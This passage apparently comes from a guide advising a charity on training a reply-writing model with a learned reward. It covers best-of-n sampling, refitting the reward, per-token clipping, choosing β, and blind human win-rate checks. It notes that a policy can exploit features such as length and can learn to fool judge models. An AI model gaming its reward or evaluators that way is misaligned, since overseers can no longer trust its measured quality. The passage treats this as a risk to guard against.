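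Other letters ask how to handle a difficult landlord, and no program can check the replies. The learned reward then has to define the task as well as the style, so the charity should put much less optimisation pressure on it. It could start by sampling 16 replies from the SFT model and using the reward only to choose the best one. If it then uses reinforcement learning, it should refit the reward, keep some old rollouts, and leave out features such as length that the policy can increase without limit. Fanconi and colleagues also clip each token's reward to a fixed range and update the discriminator several times per policy update so that the discriminator keeps up. The charity can choose β with the reweighting method, using the adviser's ratings as the independent score. It should try an ensemble last, because that would mostly remove noise.

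The decision to stop should also depend on the adviser's judgement, because a policy can learn to fool even judge models that had no part in its training. The adviser could compare replies from the policy and the SFT model without knowing which model wrote each one. The margin of error on the win rate is about 10 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 5 with 400. If the policy is not clearly ahead after 400 comparisons, the charity should keep the SFT model.
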